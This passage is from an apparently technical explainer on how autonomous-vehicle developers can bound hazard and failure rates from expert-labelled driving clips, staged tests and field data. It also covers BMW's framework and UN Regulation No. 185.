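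In every case, the correction sample has to be random. Suppose a developer uses 3,000 clips that experts reviewed because the car braked hard, and the model agrees with the experts on all of them, so the correction is zero. But the model may have learned to associate hazards with hard braking, and it could miss hundreds of hazards in calm driving without changing the correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some differences between the labelled and unlabelled data. To use that extension, the developer would need correct weights, and the same limits apply as for reweighting by a discriminator.

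Confidence intervals can also be too narrow if they ignore the dependence between clips from the same drive. When *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* treated frames from the same broadcast as independent, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of repeated samples. Allowing for the dependence raised coverage to between 93% and 95%, except in one setting with few labelled groups of frames, where it was 88%. A developer who samples whole drives instead of separate clips needs the same adjustment.

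The methods also treat the expert labels as correct, so hazards that experts miss make the estimate too low. If the model's one "false alarm" was a real hazard that the expert overlooked, the correction wrongly subtracts it. A second review of the disagreements could catch that mistake, but it wouldn't find hazards that both the expert and the model missed. Shared misses are likely if the model learned from the same experts' labels.

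### Training on unlabelled data

Unlabelled clips can improve a model without proving anything about the clips themselves. Li Auto's emergency-braking model, for example, may have learned a great deal about how traffic moves from unlabelled windows of driving. But those windows contain no record of where the model is wrong. If it overlooks a kind of hazard in all of them, its predictions will be consistent, but the hazard count will be too low.

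Angelopoulos and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their method and semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data to improve predictions. The two work well together because better training reduces disagreements with experts, and the random sample then measures how many are left. In the first example, a better model might have missed one hazard instead of four. With one missed hazard and one false alarm, the standard error would fall from 0.075 to about 0.047 percentage points.

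The developer shouldn't use the same expert labels to train the model and to correct its predictions without an adjustment. A model usually fits its training labels better than new ones, so the correction looks too small and too certain. In simulations with 10% of the data labelled, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 87% of the time. One solution is cross-fitting, which splits the labelled clips into groups and checks each group with a model trained on the others. This raised that figure to about 94% while using every label for both purposes.

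## Using the result in a vehicle safety case

A bound on the hazard rate of unlabelled clips describes recorded traffic, but a safety case has to show how much harm a vehicle may cause on future trips. The developer therefore also needs to know how often the vehicle will meet hazardous situations, how often it will fail in them, and how much harm those failures will cause.

### From a hazard rate to harm on the road

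Suppose the vehicle's future driving consists of 20-second stretches like the clips, 180 to the hour. As before, $h$ is the share of stretches that are hazardous, $a$ the chance that the vehicle fails in a hazardous one, and $b$ the chance that it fails in a harmless one. If $s$ and $s'$ are the average harm per failure in each case, the expected harm per hour is

$$R = 180\,\bigl[\,h\,a\,s + (1-h)\,b\,s'\,\bigr].$$

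The expert labels provide evidence only about $h$, and only if future driving resembles the pool. Every step from the labels to $R$ needs its own assumption:

| Step | Assumption | After a software update | In a new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of the pool | The draw was random and reviewers' sensitivity is known | No change | No change, but it describes the old city |
| How often the vehicle meets hazards | Future driving resembles the pool | Can change with the driving style | Needs new recordings |
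| How often it fails in them | Test hazards resemble those on the road | Needs new tests | Can change with unfamiliar signs or road layouts |
| How severe the outcome is | Impact speeds and victims match the injury data | Can change with speed and braking | Can change, for example with more cyclists |

An update can change which hazards the vehicle meets as well as its failure rate. If the new version leaves longer gaps, other drivers may cut in more often, and the vehicle will then meet hazards that the recording cars did not.

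A safety case for a new city needs more than a general description of the roads, because two cities can both have "urban roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h" and still differ in how often children run into the road. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed for, from the "target operating domain", where it will drive. The framework calls for naming the specific routes or areas in the target operating domain.

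The failure rate is usually the hardest number to obtain. In the running example, the experts found no hazards, so the sample contains none to test the vehicle on. The developer has to stage or simulate some, and the measured failure rate depends on the mix of hazards tested. Suppose 90% of real hazards are cut-ins, in which the vehicle fails once in 10,000 times, and 10% involve pedestrians, in which it fails once in 100. The average failure rate is then 0.11%, but a test with only cut-ins would give 0.01%.

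Testing only the most difficult cases isn't enough either, because a vehicle that passes a critical test may still fail a less critical one. The software may choose a different manoeuvre in the easier case. For example, a car might brake for a child 15 metres ahead but try to steer around one at 30 metres. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that most test methods assume a vehicle that passes a critical test will also pass less critical ones.

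### An error budget

The developer can split the permitted 5% error equally between two limits, one from the random sample and one on the reviewers' sensitivity. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are related.

With no findings in 3,000 clips, the upper limit on the share of clips that reviewers would flag is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/3000} \approx 0.123\%.$$

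If the reviewers also found all 30 of 30 planted hazards, the lower limit on their sensitivity is

$$0.025^{1/30} \approx 0.884.$$

Dividing the first limit by the second gives the combined bound at 95% confidence:

$$h \le \frac{0.123\%}{0.884} \approx 0.14\%.$$

The pool could therefore contain about 1,390 hazards, compared with about 1,000 if reviewers never missed any. This estimate assumes that planted hazards are as easy to spot as natural ones. If reviewers found 27 of the 30 planted hazards, the bound would be 0.17%.

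Enlarging the random sample would lower the bound more than planting more hazards. Planting 100 hazards and finding them all lowers it only to 0.13%. Doubling the random sample to 6,000 clean clips instead halves it to 0.07%. An uneven split can also help a little. Allowing 4% for sampling and 1% for sensitivity gives 0.125%, but the developer has to choose the split before seeing the results.

A claim about vehicle failures also needs a share of the 5%. Suppose the vehicle handles 1,000 staged hazards without a failure, and the developer divides the 5% equally among sampling, sensitivity and the staged tests. The hazard bound rises to 0.156%, and the failure rate in hazardous situations is at most 0.41%. Multiplying these two bounds together, and then by 180 stretches per hour, gives at most one failure in about 870 hours.

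One failure in 870 hours is far from the target of one in 20,000 hours in NVIDIA's example. Showing that the vehicle meets that target through staged tests alone would take about 23,000 hazards without a failure. If one failure in 1,000 killed somebody, a failure every 870 hours would mean one death per 43 million kilometres at 50 km/h, almost six times the German rate in 2019. The vehicle may be much safer than that, but this evidence can't show it. The 870-hour figure also leaves out failures in harmless situations, which would need their own limit.

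### What the developer can claim

The 3,000 reviews and 30 planted hazards support a claim like this:

> We have 95% confidence that at most about 0.14% of the 1,000,000 clips in this pool contain a situation that could lead to a collision, as defined before the review. Experts found no such situation in 3,000 clips drawn at random from the pool. They found all 30 planted hazards, and we assume that they spot natural hazards at least as reliably.

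An overclaimed version might read:

> Experts reviewed our driving data and found no hazards. A classifier could not distinguish the remaining 997,000 clips from those they reviewed. We are therefore 95% confident that the vehicle is safe.

The overclaimed version treats "none found" as "none present", although the result is compatible with more than 1,000 hazards. It also applies the 95% to the vehicle, which nobody tested. The classifier makes the claim sound stronger but adds no evidence about hazards.

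The good version of the claim is less impressive, but another team can check it by repeating the draw, reviewing the same clips and planting harder hazards. To use it in a safety case, the developer would add separate claims about future driving, failures and severity, each with its own evidence.

### BMW's framework for motorway traffic jams

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's method for combining such evidence, and how the company developed its first Level 3 system and obtained approval for it. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away from the road but can prompt them to take over. BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. This narrow domain makes it much easier to collect recordings that match future driving.

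The engineers list the scenarios in which the vehicle could cause harm and design a system with backups for each. They then collect data on how often each scenario occurs, how well each component performs and how severe a collision would be. A simulation draws many random combinations of values for these quantities to estimate the remaining risk, and a sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties affect it most. Expert labels on a random sample could provide the scenario frequencies.

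Werling and colleagues illustrate the benefit of testing components with a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Taking account of the limited data, the estimated miss probabilities are $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss is

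$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.0011\%.$$

Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. (This is an average estimate. An upper bound that low at 95% confidence would take about 270,000 stops.)

The saving depends heavily on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to two of the sensors for the same reason, such as reflective sheeting on a nearby lorry. The car would then miss about ten times as many pedestrians as predicted, but 90% of samples of 1,000 encounters would include no such pedestrian. The framework includes a separate analysis of dependent failures, which is probably the part a safety reviewer should read most closely.

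Werling and colleagues also explain why driver assistance doesn't always need the same approach. If an attentive driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, one failure every 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and a developer can demonstrate that rate by driving. Without a driver ready to step in, the acceptable rate is too low to demonstrate this way. They find that ISO 21448 recommends dividing the vehicle's risk target among its components but is vague about how.

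### The Darmstadt review of ways to reduce road testing

In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt reviewed published methods of this kind to assess how much road testing they can replace. The supplier Continental funded the project and took part in it. The review started with the distance a vehicle would have to drive in ISO 21448's emergency-braking example. The standard derives this distance from the acceptance criterion, tightened by a safety factor if necessary.

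To show that it meets the earlier invented benchmark of one event per 2 million kilometres, a system would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without braking unnecessarily. A safety factor of 2 would double that to 12 million. The developer has to repeat the calculation for every hazardous behaviour, though the same driving may count towards several of them.

The calculation assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. A software update can change the rate, so kilometres driven with the old version don't automatically count towards the new version's target.

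Betschinske and colleagues judged each approach for reducing this distance by four criteria:

- **Quantifiability:** can anyone calculate how much driving it saves?
- **Threats to validity:** what could make the result wrong?
- **Missing links:** which steps of the argument has nobody worked out yet?
- **Black-box compatibility:** does it work without access to the system's internals?

The review found several approaches promising, but every one had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing. They could still be useful, since a method that safely halves the distance driven in field tests would save a great deal of money. But a developer who uses one to avoid road testing altogether has to resolve its shortcomings first.

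By the same criteria, a random sample of expert-labelled clips does well on quantifiability, because a formula gives its bound. It also works with a black box. The main threat to its validity is that the pool of clips may differ from future driving. The safety case also needs the vehicle's failure rate, which the sample does not provide.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

The failure rate has to come from records of how the software behaved, which may lack necessary details. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examined this problem for a safety monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned movement or intervenes.

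In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions during daytime driving at 10–15 m/s through dry urban junctions with traffic lights, all with the same software version. It raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. The upper bound on the rate of missed dangers would be 0.006% if there were none and 0.018% if there were four.

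Counting all four as missed dangers is cautious for that one bound, but other claims based on the same records can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad therefore conclude that an assessor should include the uncertainty about failure types in the calculation.

Even with a detailed log, somebody has to decide which of the monitor's decisions were wrong. If the monitor allowed a movement and nothing else intervened, the next few seconds usually show whether it was right. If the monitor intervened, a safe outcome doesn't prove that the intervention was necessary, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad treat these judgements as credible and don't model errors in them. A developer whose labels come from fallible reviewers would need to account for both kinds of uncertainty.

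Reviewed clips labelled "hazard" without a type can support a bound on the hazard rate, but the developer can't later work out how many of the hazards involved cyclists, who are likely to suffer more severe injuries. Recording the type, the place and each reviewer's original answer takes little effort during the review, and reconstructing them later takes much more.

### What the 2026 UN regulation asks of manufacturers

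On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules don't cover driver assistance. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that countries voted to add the same rules to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for members to recognise each other's approvals.

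The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

The manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Credible simulation matters especially for the failure rate, because developers will probably simulate most of the hazards they test. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report serious incidents. Auditors check the manufacturer's safety management throughout.

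The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also called for independent assessment, since otherwise the manufacturer alone could decide in its safety case that its vehicle is safe enough.

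### Scenario selection and statistical confidence

The regulation has rules on scenario selection, which Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes. The manufacturer must explain how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures. The safety case must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge whether the simulations, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the claims.

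None of the quoted paragraphs sets a confidence level, a sample size or a maximum failure rate, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend its own numbers. That fits what a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026, according to *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

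Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates the rules when it summarizes them as "miles driven is not evidence", because real-world testing is one of the three kinds of test the quoted paragraphs require. Coverage also can't replace a bound on the failure rate, so a manufacturer would do better to report both.

The rules may become more specific. Officials have drafted guidance that explains the requirements without adding new ones, with adoption planned for March 2027. A British paper from September 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements with no matching assessment rules, and vice versa. The agenda for the next phase, which runs until 2029, includes further work on testing and evidence for the safety case.

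### Scenarios chosen by an outsider

In April 2026, the engineering organisation SAE proposed that assessors could request tests of scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary those it had already tested, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes don't explicitly include this right. But they require reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions before a safety case can be accepted, so an assessor who found a serious gap could presumably withhold approval until the manufacturer filled it.

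Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal from the same month, again as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they may use the claims in the safety case to choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system is designed for.

Scenarios that the developer didn't choose are valuable because the same company usually writes the definition of the hazard, trains the reviewers, picks the planted hazards and adjusts the software until it passes the tests. If nobody there has thought of a fire hose lying across the road, it will be missing from every one of these steps, and the results will agree with each other despite the omission.

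An assessor could also plant hazards in the expert review. Suppose reviewers find all 30 of the developer's hazards but only 24 of the assessor's 30. Using only the assessor's set reduces the lower limit on sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.61 and raises the bound on the hazard rate from 0.14% to 0.20%. The assessor's hazards may be harder to spot than natural ones, which would make 0.20% too cautious. But the difference would show that the original bound depended on who picked the examples.

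Scenarios chosen this way can't provide a failure rate, because they aren't a random sample of future driving. But one failure is enough to disprove a claim such as "the vehicle always stops for people in the road". Once the developer has used that scenario to fix the software, the assessor needs new scenarios for the next test.

### Field data after launch

Field data test the whole argument because the vehicle drives the real routes with the real software. The results reflect any mismatch between the pool and the road, any hazard that reviewers missed, and any difference between staged and natural situations. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to keep monitoring after release, including checking whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

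The developer should write down in advance what the safety case predicts. With the earlier limit of one failure in 870 hours, 10,000 hours on the road should produce no more than about 11.5 failures on average. If the fleet has 25, something in the argument is almost certainly wrong, because a fleet failing at the limit rate would have 25 or more less than once in 1,000 cases. The count wouldn't show which assumption was wrong, so the developer would have to look at the incidents to find out whether hazards were more common than expected or the software handled them worse.

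Comparing the prediction with the result requires the number of hours or miles driven as well as the number of failures, because 25 failures could come from 2,000 hours of driving or 200,000. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the distance driven with the system engaged, and whether the vehicle was outside its intended conditions or had remote help at the time.

Good early results are much weaker evidence than bad ones. A vehicle exactly at the limit would complete its first 1,000 hours without a failure 32% of the time. Frequent software updates prolong this problem. If a fleet drives 10,000 hours in a year but receives ten software versions, each version is driven for only about 1,000 hours. Before adding those hours together, the developer needs a reason to believe that each new version is at least as safe as the one before it.
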